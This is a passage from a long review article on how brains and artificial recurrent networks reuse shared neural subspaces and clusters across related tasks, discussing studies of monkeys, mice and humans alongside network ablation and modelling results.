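A more serious limitation is that the experiment separates whole tasks, while the theory of motifs is about operations within tasks. In the softplus network, an index of 0.73 means that ablation reduced accuracy by at least about 73 points on the task of choosing the stronger stimulus. A network that had lost only the ability to compare, and still responded to one of the two stimuli at random, would be right about half the time and lose no more than 50 points. The ablation must therefore have disrupted more than the comparison. Testing the claim about motifs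 in tanh networks would require removing the subspace that contains a motif, such as the ring attractor, and checking that the network fails at all the tasks that need it but can still do the others.

Training on tasks one after another can also blur specialisation, even with softplus. The 2019 study trained some networks this way, using a method that protects weights important for earlier tasks. In these networks, most units took part about equally in the two decision tasks that rely on different channels, instead of falling into clear groups. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys that performed similar tasks looked more like these networks than like the clustered ones. An absence of specialised cells in an adult animal may therefore reflect how the animal learned, and is weak evidence against specialised directions.

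### Economic choices

All the networks described so far learned from examples that came with the correct output, which is not how animals learn in the laboratory. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives only rewards as feedback. They also made each unit either excitatory or inhibitory, as most models of the cortex do, with four excitatory units for every inhibitory one.

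Twenty networks were trained on five kinds of choice. In the standard task, the network chooses between quantities of two goods, one worth more than the other. The risky task adds probabilities, the bundles task offers combinations of goods, and the ternary task has three options. In the sequential task, the two offers appear one after the other, so the network has to remember the first.

When the rule cue appeared, before any offers, activity in the standard, risky, bundles and ternary tasks occupied largely the same subspace, while activity in the sequential task occupied one nearly at right angles to it. Battista and colleagues conclude that the cue becomes mostly redundant for the four similar tasks, because training has given the network a common internal context for them. This overlap alone doesn't prove that the network uses the same mechanism to choose in all four tasks, because it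 might not distinguish between their cues but still handle the offers differently.

Activity during the choice is better evidence. In all the tasks, the direction with the most variance tracked the value of the chosen option, and the next direction tracked which option it was. Battista and colleagues measured dimensionality by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 2 if the variance is spread equally over only two directions. The networks' ratio was about 2 in tasks with two options and about 3 in the ternary task. The networks kept the existing code and added a direction for the third option.

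Ablation supports this picture. Grouping the units by their variance across tasks revealed a cluster that all five tasks used, one specialised for the ternary task and one for the sequential task. Silencing the common cluster severely impaired every task, while silencing either specialised cluster mainly impaired its own task, a double dissociation. So even the sequential task, despite its separate subspace in the cue period, depends on the common cluster.

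The tasks seem to share the comparison between options. When Battista and colleagues removed all the recurrent connections between units, the networks could no longer choose, but they kept information about the value of the offers, which came from the input weights. The recurrent connections let the options compete. Excitatory units for one option drive inhibitory units, which suppress the excitatory units for the other. Battista and colleagues found this arrangement in all five tasks.

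Training networks on a single task shows which skills include others. Networks trained only on the ternary task performed the standard and risky tasks with high accuracy without further training. Those trained only on the standard task failed badly on the sequential task, which requires memory that they lacked. Networks learned the ternary, bundles and sequential tasks in fewer trials if they had first learned the standard task, and in fewer still if they had then learned the risky one. These counts exclude the trials spent on the earlier tasks, and all the weights could change, so this is weaker evidence for the reuse of intact parts than the experiment in which Driscoll and colleagues froze everything but one input.

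The overlap between task subspaces depends on the network's architecture as well as on the tasks. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) compares an ordinary multitask network with one that has a common recurrent core and a small add-on, or adapter, that modifies its dynamics. In the ordinary network, activity for different tasks occupied nearly the same subspace. In the adapter network, it was highly separated, although it passed through the same core and readout. The same circuit in a brain area may therefore perform two tasks even if recordings show them in separate subspaces.

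## Recordings from animals switching between related tasks

Researchers can record and silence every unit of an artificial network, but electrodes in an animal's brain record only a small sample of its neurons. Most evidence that brains reuse parts therefore comes from decoders. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) tested whether brains reuse parts across tasks as multitask networks do. They trained two monkeys on three tasks, one of which combines a part from each of the other two.

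### Three tasks with shared parts

In each task, the monkey looked at a central point, saw a coloured shape and moved its eyes to one of four targets. The shapes ranged from what the researchers called a "bunny" to a "tee", and the colours ranged from red to green. Shape and colour varied independently, and the monkey had to judge which extreme the relevant feature was closer to. The number in each task's name below gives the axis of the eye movement.

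| Task | Feature to judge | Correct eye movement |
|---|---|---|
| Shape-1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
| Colour-1 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |
| Colour-2 | Colour | Green: lower left. Red: upper right |

Colour-1 combines the colour judgement of Colour-2 with the eye movements of Shape-1. But the monkeys had practised the tasks for months, so the combination was not new to them.

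The task changed without warning once a monkey's accuracy reached 70%. The response axis changed at every switch, and only Colour-2 used axis 2, so a block of Colour-2 always came between blocks of the other two tasks. The axis also made Colour-2 easy to recognise, and the monkeys reached 85% accuracy in it by trial 15. After a switch back to axis 1, they still had to work out whether shape or colour mattered. Their accuracy at trial 15 was 47% in Shape-1 and 62% in Colour-1, and it rose to 71% and 77% by trial 75.

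Tafazoli and colleagues recorded 1,081 neurons in five regions: the lateral prefrontal cortex, the frontal eye fields (which help control eye movements), the parietal cortex, the anterior inferior temporal cortex (which helps recognise objects) and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions). In every region, single neurons responded to mixtures of the task variables. To study population activity, the researchers pooled the neurons from all sessions into one population.

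### Reading colour with a decoder from another task

On correct trials of Colour-1, red always goes with a movement to the lower right, so a decoder trained and tested within this task might detect the planned movement instead of the colour. To address this, Tafazoli and colleagues trained a decoder in Colour-2, where the targets are different, and tested it in Colour-1. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, the decoder could distinguish red from green starting about 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. A decoder trained in Colour-1 also worked in Colour-2, starting at about 84 milliseconds.

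Even with different targets, a code for left and right could carry over between the two colour tasks. Red calls for a movement to the right in both, to the upper target in one and the lower target in the other, and green calls for a movement to the left. Three further results make it unlikely that this explains the shared colour signal. The signal appeared well before signals about the response, which the researchers could first decode at 115 milliseconds in Shape-1 and 133 milliseconds in Colour-1. The colour code also carried over between Colour-1 and Shape-1, although it was weak in Shape-1, where colour doesn't determine the response. Finally, the result held after additional controls for movement.

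The same kind of test for eye movements used the two tasks that share axis 1. A decoder trained to read the response in Shape-1 could read it in Colour-1, and the reverse. The regions differed in what they shared:

| Region | Neurons | Colour code shared across tasks | Response code shared across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | 480 | Yes | Yes |
| Anterior inferior temporal cortex | 239 | Weakly and later | Yes |
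| Frontal eye fields | 149 | Weakly and later | Yes |
| Parietal cortex | 64 | Weakly and later | Yes |
| Striatum | 149 | Not detected | Yes |

"Later" here means later than the colour signal that a decoder trained within the same task could read. In the frontal eye fields, for example, colour information appeared first in a task-specific form and then in the shared form. Sample size can't fully explain the differences between regions, although small samples do make decoders less reliable. An ordinary decoder could read colour in the striatum, and a sample of the same size from the frontal eye fields did show some sharing. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that a brain may benefit from both kinds of code, because shared codes let learning carry over between tasks and separate codes prevent interference.

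The researchers didn't test any artificial network. They cite multitask networks as systems already known to reuse representations and computations, and describe it as uncertain whether the brain does the same. Some news coverage nevertheless presented these results as showing an ability that brains have and AI lacks.

### From colour to the right eye movement

Colour-1 and Colour-2 require different responses to the same colour, so a shared colour code is useful only if the brain can send the colour information to different places. Tafazoli and colleagues examined this step during Colour-1 by reading the colour with a decoder trained on Colour-2 and the response with a decoder trained on Shape-1. The response signal appeared 63 milliseconds after the colour signal.

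They then measured how strongly each decoder responded on each trial, and correlated the two strengths for every pair of moments. A strong colour signal at one moment predicted a strong response signal slightly later, as expected if colour information flows into the response subspace. In Colour-1, the colour signal predicted later activity along axis 1 but not axis 2, and in Colour-2 it predicted later activity along axis 2 but not axis 1.

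This specificity makes it less likely that the correlation simply reflects the monkey's alertness, which would probably strengthen signals on both axes. The evidence is still correlational, because the researchers didn't disrupt the colour subspace to see whether the response failed. The recordings also capture only the codes at the start and end of the computation, so they show that a stimulus is converted into a response but not what mechanism converts it. Driscoll and colleagues could examine the fixed points that performed this conversion in their networks.

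### How beliefs about the task changed the code

Unlike the artificial networks described earlier, the monkeys received no cue identifying the task, so Tafazoli and colleagues looked for an internal signal that did. They trained a decoder to distinguish Shape-1 from Colour-1 using prefrontal activity recorded before the stimulus appeared. The training trials came from the ends of blocks, when the monkeys usually knew the task. They then applied the decoder to the start of new blocks to estimate which task the monkey believed it was doing.

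The estimate depended on the preceding tasks. When a monkey had done Shape-1, then Colour-2, and then started Colour-1, the decoder identified the task as Colour-1 42% of the time at trial 40, slightly below chance. By trial 110 this had risen to 54%. When the previous task on axis 1 had also been Colour-1, the figure was already 67% at trial 40. The monkeys were also about 10 percentage points more accurate over the first 20 trials of these blocks. During the intervening Colour-2 block, the decoder could identify the earlier task with 62% accuracy. The monkeys seem to have kept their last belief about axis 1 while doing a task that didn't require it.

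As monkeys switched from expecting Shape-1 to expecting Colour-1, decoding accuracy for the shared colour code rose from 64% to 69%. Shape decoding fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. The response code stayed stable, as one would expect if both tasks use the same eye movements. The strength of the belief signal before the stimulus predicted the strength of the colour code after it, which suggests that belief controls how much the brain uses each subspace. However, the changes are small, and the increase in colour decoding was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

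The change was mainly in scale. In the toy system with one shape cell and one colour cell, it would correspond to multiplying the colour cell's activity by a number above 1 and the shape cell's by a number below 1. The square becomes a rectangle that is longer in the colour direction than in the shape direction. The directions don't change, so a colour decoder from another task still works, but shape, the irrelevant feature, has less influence on anything that sums the two cells.

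Tafazoli and colleagues measured this with the logarithm of the ratio of the stimuli's separation by colour to their separation by shape. The index showed stronger separation by colour in the two colour tasks and by shape in Shape-1, and it shifted towards colour as the monkeys discovered that they were doing Colour-1. The frontal eye fields and parietal cortex also rescaled their codes, but the inferior temporal cortex did not, so it may keep a more neutral description of the stimulus. The prefrontal cortex suppressed the wrong response axis within about three to six trials of a switch, much faster than it suppressed the irrelevant feature. This fits the monkeys' behaviour, since they could tell almost at once which axis was in use.

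Rescaling doesn't explain all the learning. In blocks where the previous task on axis 1 had also been Colour-1, the monkeys still improved over time, but their prefrontal colour code did not get stronger. Colour information did increase in the frontal eye fields, and the researchers suggest it may consolidate there as the monkeys become more certain.

It is unknown whether shared subspaces help with new tasks. Tafazoli and colleagues note that sharing should make it easier to apply what is learned in one task to another, but they leave testing this to future work.

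### Memory codes under different rules

Monkeys also reuse a neural code for remembered locations when the rule changes what they should do with the memory. *Compositional architecture* compares a "look" task, in which a monkey had to move towards remembered locations, with a "no-look" task, in which it had to avoid them. Prefrontal activity represented the locations in largely the same low-dimensional subspace in both tasks, and represented the task in a subspace at right angles to the first. Changing the task therefore shifts the population activity but leaves the memory code largely unchanged.

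The networks of Driscoll and colleagues also used one memory code for opposite rules, but it stored the direction of the upcoming response. The monkeys seem to have stored the locations they saw and applied the rule later. Two tasks can therefore share a code either before or after the rule is applied, so a match between decoders doesn't by itself establish that a brain and a network divide the computation in the same way.

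In *Working memory expands shared task representations in cortex*, mice in a virtual environment alternated between a navigation task that required memory and a simpler task with similar sights and movements. The need for memory expanded the tasks' shared representations, which suggests that a brain can add to a shared representation instead of replacing it.

Remembering a sequence is harder because the same location may come first on one trial and third on another. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* discusses an experiment in which monkeys saw three targets in turn, chosen from six arranged in a hexagon, and after a delay had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, prefrontal activity contained three nearly orthogonal subspaces, one for each position in the sequence. Within each subspace, the six locations again formed a hexagon.

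This resembles Smolensky's tensor products, with positions in the sequence as the roles and locations as the fillers. Tests of cross-condition generalisation can miss this kind of composition. If the subspaces are at right angles, a decoder trained to read the first target's location will be near chance for the second, even though the brain represents both items in the same format and keeps track of their order. To detect the shared format, researchers have to look for a consistent map from one subspace to the next.

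### One memory subspace for a sound and an action

Tafazoli and colleagues showed that a brain can represent a variable the same way in two tasks. A full memory module would also hold different variables at different times. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) looked for such a module in mice. *Nature Neuroscience* published the work in August 2026.

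Each mouse heard two tones, each either low (3 kHz) or high (14 kHz), separated by a one-second delay. After another one-second delay, the mouse had to lick a spout if the tones were the same and refrain if they were different. It had to remember the first tone during the first delay, but by the second delay it knew the correct response and could remember that instead. The mice were right on 76% of trials.

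The 2025 preprint analysed 515 neurons from the medial prefrontal cortex of six mice and 241 from the posterior parietal cortex of four. *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*, an account of the published version by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, mentions recordings from thousands of neurons.

Osako and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish low from high tones during the first delay, then tested whether it could distinguish upcoming licks from no-licks during the second delay. In the prefrontal cortex, the decoder performed better than chance, as did one trained on the response and tested on the tone. A lingering memory of the first tone can't explain this, because a low first tone was equally likely to be followed by a lick or no lick. Transfer between the tone and the response was weaker in the parietal cortex.

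The first and second tones also shared a code. A decoder trained on the first tone could decode the second in both areas, and the code persisted when mice only listened to tones with the spout out of reach. In that passive session, however, a decoder trained on the response could no longer decode the remembered tone. In the active task, the directions for the two kinds of memory were closer together in sessions where the mice performed better, although this correlation comes from only 16 prefrontal sessions.

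Osako and colleagues interpret the shared subspace as a mechanism for maintaining information of any kind. However, the decoder consistently matched low tones with licking and high tones with not licking in all the animals, which has no obvious explanation if the subspace simply stored one of two options. The researchers suggest that the pairing comes from early training, when the mice heard only low-low and low-high pairs, so a low second tone meant they should lick. The shared subspace may therefore partly represent a learned association with reward. Controls ruled out the licking movement itself and a general bias towards one tone as explanations. It would be useful to train some mice with the opposite pairs and see whether the matching reverses.

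### Clusters in mice and silencing in networks

The shared subspaces could involve all the neurons or separate groups of them. To find out which, Osako and colleagues described each neuron by 16 numbers, its average activity in four periods of each of the four kinds of trial. If neurons mix their responses at random, these profiles should form a single cloud whose only preferred directions come from correlations between the numbers. The real profiles were significantly more structured. A mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds, divided the prefrontal neurons into four clusters and the parietal neurons into three.

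One prefrontal cluster distinguished the tones while they were playing, and another distinguished both tones and responses during the delays. A third carried information about the tones and the coming response, and the fourth may have reflected a bias in the mouse's behaviour. The clusters didn't correspond to separate locations within the prefrontal cortex or to differences in the shape of the neurons' electrical signals.

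To show that these clusters are modules in the sense of double dissociation, researchers would have to silence one cluster at a time in the animal. Osako and colleagues used light to suppress excitatory neurons throughout the prefrontal or parietal cortex of mice at six different times in a trial. Suppression at nearly all of these times reduced accuracy, so the areas are necessary for the task, but it affected every cluster in an area at once. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the team now plans to inhibit the clusters themselves during different parts of the task.

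The silencing of single clusters took place in artificial networks. Osako and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 450 units to do two things together: solve the task and reproduce recorded activity. The training procedure minimised

L = Σ M·(z − ẑ)² + Σ (r − r̂)²

where z is the network's output and ẑ the correct output, r is a unit's activity and r̂ the average activity of the prefrontal neuron it has to imitate. M weights the output errors by their importance at each moment. Of the 450 units, 389 imitated neurons from the tone cluster or the memory cluster, and the remaining 61 were free.

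Across 20 such networks, silencing the tone cluster while a tone was playing impaired performance, as did silencing the memory cluster late in a delay. Silencing either cluster at other times did little harm. Cutting the connections from the tone cluster to the memory cluster while a tone was playing also impaired performance, so the tone cluster seems to pass information to the memory cluster.

These results show that a network with this activity can solve the task using separate modules, but they are weaker evidence that the mouse brain does so. The training required each unit to behave like a neuron from one of the two most specialised clusters, which largely determines when each group carries information. The networks also left out the prefrontal cluster that represented both tones and responses, whose neurons were the most likely to weaken the dissociation. Many different patterns of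 connections can produce the same recorded activity, so a network that matches the activity may not respond to silencing as the brain would.

### Components found without labels

A decoder can detect only variables that an experimenter has chosen, such as colour or response, so it would miss a reusable part that nobody had labelled. Sparse Component Analysis, a method that Joshua Glaser's group published in *Neuron* in 2026, doesn't need such labels. It describes population activity as a sum of orthogonal components and favours those that are active only part of the time.

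The group found reused components in the motor cortex of monkeys, the nervous system of a small worm and artificial networks. Applying the same method to all three allows a more direct comparison than separate analyses would. But the method assumes that components are brief and orthogonal, which may account for some of the similarity.

### Do neurons in the cortex form clusters?

The largest analysis of this question, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found few clusters outside the primary sensory areas. It used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory consortium, covering about 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. The image was more likely to appear on the left in some blocks of trials and on the right in others.

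For each neuron, the researchers estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward, whisker movements and the type of block. They treated these eight estimates as the neuron's coordinates in an eight-dimensional space. They then used an algorithm to divide the neurons in each region into groups, and calculated a score that compared each neuron's distance from members of its own group with its distance from the nearest neuron outside that group.

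A clustering algorithm always returns clusters, even for a smooth cloud of points. If the cloud is elongated, for example, the algorithm may split the two ends into convincing clusters although there is no gap between them. Posani and colleagues therefore generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, and ran the algorithm on those too. The real neurons counted as clustered only if they scored higher than the artificial ones.

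Only three areas passed this test: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive areas, with a correlation of −0.63 between a region's position in this hierarchy and its clustering score. When the researchers pooled neurons from the whole cortex, clusters reappeared, because different regions tend to do different things. Pooling the prefrontal areas alone produced no significant clustering.

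Posani and colleagues also explain why clusters should limit dimensionality. Suppose 100 neurons respond identically to shape alone, and another 100 respond identically to colour alone. Their combined activity varies in only two directions, so no linear decoder can read the exclusive-or grouping. More generally, if neurons form k groups with identical responses within each group, activity across M conditions can vary in at most k or M directions, whichever is smaller. Responses within real clusters are less uniform, but regions with stronger clustering still tended to have lower dimensionality (correlation −0.75).

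*Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026, *Nature*) reports that a linear decoder could read more than 90% of the possible groupings of conditions in every region. It also reports that separability is at its maximum throughout the cortex once one accounts for the information each area encodes.

In the Zuckerman Institute's account of that version, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the study's senior author, Stefano Fusi, says that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions. His team also wants to test whether the balance between specialised and mixed neurons depends on the task.

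Other researchers have found clusters in frontal areas. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) compares recordings from mouse frontal cortex with artificial neurons that combine the same population signals at random. The real neurons fell into groups that mostly carried different signals, although the group for choices also carried some information about stimuli and actions. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes similar reports of rat prefrontal neurons that respond specifically to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, another senior author of the study by Posani and colleagues, argues that experiments with a single electrode can miss quieter neurons with more varied responses. But this can't explain the clusters that Osako and colleagues found, because they used probes that record many neurons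 at once.

### How shared subspaces and mixed neurons could coexist

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when modules made of cells are distinguished from modules made of directions in population activity. Tafazoli and colleagues found that monkey prefrontal cortex resembled the rotated toy code, with mixed responses in single neurons but a colour subspace that carried over between tasks. Finding that neurons rarely form clusters is therefore not evidence against shared subspaces.

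A high-dimensional population can still have a few strong directions that keep their meaning across tasks, along with many weaker ones that represent particular combinations, like the toy code with a moderately active conjunction cell. Posani and colleagues measured how many groupings a decoder could read, which doesn't show how well a decoder trained in one condition would work in another.

The disagreement about clusters is harder to resolve, because the studies overlap in anatomy. Osako and colleagues define the medial prefrontal cortex to include the anterior cingulate and prelimbic areas, and Posani and colleagues found no significant clusters in the parts of these areas that they tested. Osako and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. The wheel task links the position of an image fairly directly to a movement, while in the tone task the right response to one tone depends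 on the other. The wheel task also lacks the tone task's delays, so neurons that specialise in holding a memory have little chance to stand out.

The choice of statistics also makes the number of clusters uncertain. Osako and colleagues used a mixture model that allowed each cluster to stretch along the 16 measured features, but not diagonally between them. If neurons' activity in one period is correlated with their activity in another, even a single cloud of neurons will be tilted, and the model may need several clusters to describe it. Their separate test for structure avoids this problem by using artificial neurons with the same correlations, but it detects any excess of neurons with similar profiles, which can occur without gaps between groups.

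Results from artificial networks leave it unclear whether neurons should form clusters. Driscoll and colleagues argued that units form clusters when their activity can't be negative, and firing rates can't be negative either. But a neuron that fires steadily at rest can respond by firing more or less, which makes it more like a tanh unit, whose activity can be negative. Neurons may also specialise less during choices than units in artificial networks do. All five economic tasks relied on a common cluster in Battista and colleagues' networks, whereas The Transmitter reports that Benjamin Hayden's team found the brain used a diverse population of neurons for a risky choice.

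The most informative experiment would record the same prefrontal neurons in both the wheel task and the tone task, and test for clusters the same way in each. If clusters appeared only in the tone task, the difference between the studies would reflect what the tasks require. If clusters appeared in both tasks but contained different neurons in each, they would be specific to the task rather than fixed modules that the brain reuses. Silencing the memory cluster during each task's delay would then show whether mice need the same cells to remember a tone and an action.

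## Recordings made while a task is being learned

Tafazoli and colleagues recorded from monkeys that had practised the three tasks for months. The colour code shared across the tasks may have formed during that training, or it may have existed before it. To find out how such codes arise, researchers have to record from before the animal knows the task until it has learned it.

### Monkeys learning an exclusive-or rule

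Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026, *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*) recorded from two monkeys starting with their first session on a new rule. On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle, followed by a square or a diamond. A reward followed only blue with a square and green with a diamond. This is an exclusive-or rule, so neither colour nor shape predicts the reward on its own. Each shape was also either narrow or broad, but its width never affected the reward.

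The monkeys only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. Looking away ended the trial, and as training went on they looked away more often on trials that would bring no reward. The researchers used this as their measure of learning and divided the sessions into four stages.

They recorded 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex during this experiment and compared them with two idealised populations. In the "random" population, each neuron responds to colour, shape and their combination in random proportions. In the "minimal" population, neurons respond only to the combination. The toy system resembles the random population when its conjunction cell is as strong as the other two. Every grouping is then readable, but the code for shape doesn't carry over between colours. If only the conjunction cell remains, the system resembles the minimal population. The four kinds of item collapse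 to two points, one for red triangles and blue circles and one for the other two kinds, and only the exclusive-or grouping is readable.

At the start of training, the real neurons were indistinguishable from the random population, and decoders could read colour, shape and their combination. By the last stage, decoding of colour, shape and width was less accurate, but decoding of the combination had not changed. Shattering dimensionality had also fallen. The direction with the most variance accounted for 58% of the total variance, up from 47%, and the neurons' preferences had become more like those of the minimal population.

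This code is simpler but not more compositional. Late in the trial, it increasingly represented one particular combination of colour and shape at the expense of each feature separately. This helps predict this reward but leaves the monkey no separate parts to recombine for a different rule.

The result has two possible confounds. First, the combination of colour and shape exactly matched whether a reward was coming, so the surviving signal may be an expectation of reward. Second, the late samples came from different tissue, because the researchers advanced the electrodes by at least 62.5 micrometres before each session to find new cells, which adds up to about a millimetre over one monkey's 17 sessions. A general loss of signal can't explain the result, because decoding of the combination did not weaken. Wójcik and colleagues also reanalysed older recordings from four other monkeys, made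 before and after they learned to judge whether two stimuli matched. The code again moved towards the minimal one, even though correct answers in that task earned a reward on both matching and non-matching trials. However, those monkeys had only watched the stimuli before training, so the change could reflect the switch from watching to responding as well as learning.

### New colours under the same rule

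In a second experiment, the researchers added two new colours, pink and khaki, one meaning the same as blue and the other the same as green. Until the shape appears, the colour tells the monkey only which shape will be rewarded, which the researchers call the context. The monkey can't yet predict the reward, so the first confound doesn't affect activity in this period.

The prefrontal code changed in an unexpected order. At first it distinguished mainly between old and new colours, probably because the new ones were unfamiliar. It then resembled the random population before moving towards a code for context alone. A steady drift in electrode depth would not readily produce this sequence.

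The codes for old and new colours also became aligned. In the first stage, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not reliably predict its preference between pink and khaki (a correlation of −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours could read the context from the other pair about as well as an ordinary context decoder. Ordinary decoding of context didn't improve over the same period, so the format of the information had changed rather than its amount. The code for shape became aligned across the two sets of colours in a similar way.

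The code for the combination carried over between the old and new colours from the start. Wójcik and colleagues suggest this was because the shapes were familiar. An expectation of reward would also be the same for both sets of colours, which makes this result harder to interpret.

The monkeys picked out unrewarded trials better in their first three sessions with the new colours than in their first three on the original task. The shared context code was still weak at that point, so it probably explains only part of the benefit.

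The same study trained artificial networks, with a single layer of 400 units, to predict the reward. The training procedure minimised

L = H(p, z) + (λ/2n)·‖r‖²

where H(p, z) measures the error in the predicted probability of reward, ‖r‖² is the total squared activity of the n units, and λ sets the cost of that activity. With λ = 0, the units kept a random mixture of preferences. With λ = 20, they ended up responding only to the relevant variable, as in the minimal population. A network that starts with a random mixture has no reason to remove the irrelevant parts unless something penalises them.

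The networks match the monkeys at the end of learning but get there differently, because the monkeys had to construct the exclusive-or combination and the context themselves, while the networks received both as inputs. Since the researchers supplied the exclusive-or combination, the networks had only to learn which inputs to ignore. When the same network is used to model the second experiment, the context input already has the same form for old and new colours.

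### Parallel geometry in people who make the inference

Shared codes should be most useful when someone has to infer something they haven't yet experienced. Hristos Courellis, Juri Minxha and colleagues tested this in 17 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes the team's 2024 paper in *Nature*.

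The participants learned by trial and error which of two buttons earned money for each picture. Then the correct button changed for every picture at once, without warning. After a mistake or two, a participant could infer that the correct button had also changed for the remaining pictures.

The researchers recorded more than 3,000 neurons in all. Hippocampal activity under the two rules formed parallel planes when participants made the inference successfully and was disordered when they failed. Participants who learned the associations from verbal instructions developed very similar geometry, so this structure doesn't require the weeks of practice that the monkeys had.

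The parallel geometry appeared only in the hippocampus, not in the amygdala or the frontal areas recorded. In the work on monkeys, by contrast, prefrontal neurons also had shared codes. The difference may be due to the monkeys' much longer training, or to electrodes being in different parts of the frontal lobe. The link between the geometry and success is a correlation. Paying attention might have led to both tidier activity and better inferences, without one causing the other.

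### Places that look alike

In the monkeys' second experiment, learning made the codes for different colours more alike. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) found that mice's codes for identical-looking places became different as the animals learned.

Eleven mice ran on a ball through a virtual corridor 230 centimetres long. A pattern near the start indicated whether water would be available at a near or a far reward zone. The rest of the corridor, much of it plain grey, looked the same in both kinds of trial, so the mouse had to remember the pattern as it ran.

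The mice learned in a fairly consistent order. At first they licked everywhere, then mainly at the two reward zones, then they stopped licking once they had received water, and finally they licked only near the correct zone. During this learning, the researchers imaged calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire, in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. They followed about 3,950 cells per mouse across sessions.

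On the first day, activity in the different grey stretches of the corridor was moderately correlated in most mice. By the third day, much of this correlation had disappeared. The codes for the same place in near and far trials then separated too, usually first just before the far reward zone and later just before the near one, and ended up almost at right angles. At the very start of the corridor, where the mouse can't know which kind of trial it is in, the correlation between the two kinds of trial rose instead.

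Some cells that had fired in several grey stretches later fired in only one. Others that had fired in both kinds of trial stopped firing in one kind, and some silent cells became active in a single place on a single kind of trial. The cells formed a continuum rather than distinct types.

Sun and colleagues call the result a state machine, meaning a set of distinct states with rules for moving from one to the next. Two further experiments suggest that mice can reuse it. When three of the mice had to learn new indicator patterns, they needed an average of 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original pair. Activity changed little except near the patterns. The mice may also have learned faster because they already knew the corridor and where to lick.

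The researchers also lengthened some grey stretches on occasional trials. On near trials, cells that normally fired just before the near reward kept firing through the extra distance. On far trials, activity skipped ahead to the state that normally comes before the far reward, then reset when the near reward zone came into view. The cells therefore seem to track the mouse's stage in the task more than the distance it has run.

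### Predicting well without separating the states

Sun and colleagues then trained several kinds of artificial network to predict the next symbol in sequences that stood for what the mice saw. The networks included ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they store) and transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. All predicted the sequence accurately. But in LSTMs, transformers and recurrent networks with common activation functions, activity in identical-looking places remained highly correlated across the two kinds of trial.

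A small example shows why accuracy doesn't require separation. Suppose a network with two units has activity (10, 1) just before the near reward zone on near trials and (10, −1) at the same place on far trials. The cosine of the angle between these patterns is 99/101, or 0.98, so they are almost parallel. If the output depends only on the second unit, the network can distinguish the trials perfectly. Training penalises wrong predictions, and the large shared component causes none. The activity needs to differ only in directions that affect the output. Separate states are even less necessary in a transformer, because it can attend to the indicator pattern that came before the grey symbols.

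Many different neural codes can therefore support the same level of performance. Similarly, *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes behavioural strategies that can be equally successful at a task but produce different geometries in neural activity.

Recurrent networks with a softmax activation function did develop the mice's code. Softmax divides each unit's activity by the total over all units, so a unit can become more active only if others become less active. Different units therefore tend to be most active in different states, which makes the states' activity patterns nearly orthogonal. A spiking network with similar competition between units also separated the states, without an explicit task to optimise. It learned through a Hebbian rule, which adjusts each connection according to the timing of activity in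 the two cells it joins. LSTMs separated the states only when trained with an added penalty for correlated activity.

Networks trained by the same method ended up with different codes, so the learning algorithm alone doesn't determine the code. Preventing negative activity isn't enough to separate the states either, because some networks with that constraint failed to separate them. Similarly, the networks in the monkey study matched the brain only when the researchers added a constraint that the task didn't require.

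A clone-structured causal graph, which is a statistical model of hidden states rather than a neural network, matched the mice best. It starts with 100 interchangeable states, or clones, for each symbol and learns only how likely each state is to follow another. One clone of "grey" can come to precede the near reward and another the far reward, even though both produce the same symbol. This was the only model that consistently reproduced both the order in which the mice's codes separated and the final result. The softmax and Hebbian networks often separated the codes for the area before the near reward too early in learning.

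However, the order in which the codes separated depended on how the researchers translated the corridor into symbols. In the main simulations, the sight of the reward zone came before the water. When they reversed these two symbols, the model reached the same final states, but it often began by separating the codes for the stretch before the near reward. The main version is reasonable because mice see the zone before they reach the water. Still, the match in order would be stronger evidence for the model if it held for every sensible set of symbols.

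### Why dimensionality can fall while codes separate

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, offer a theory that helps reconcile the monkeys with the mice. They consider a downstream neuron that learns yes-or-no tasks from p examples each. All the tasks depend on the same few underlying variables, such as an animal's position and speed. The neuron's weights are essentially the average activity for "yes" minus the average activity for "no". Under a Gaussian approximation, its average error rate on new examples is

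E = (1/π)·arctan √[π/(2p·c²·D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1]

Here c measures how strongly neurons track the underlying variables, and D is the participation ratio of the population activity. The term f is high when different variables have separate, equally strong coding directions, and s is high when little of the noise lies along those directions.

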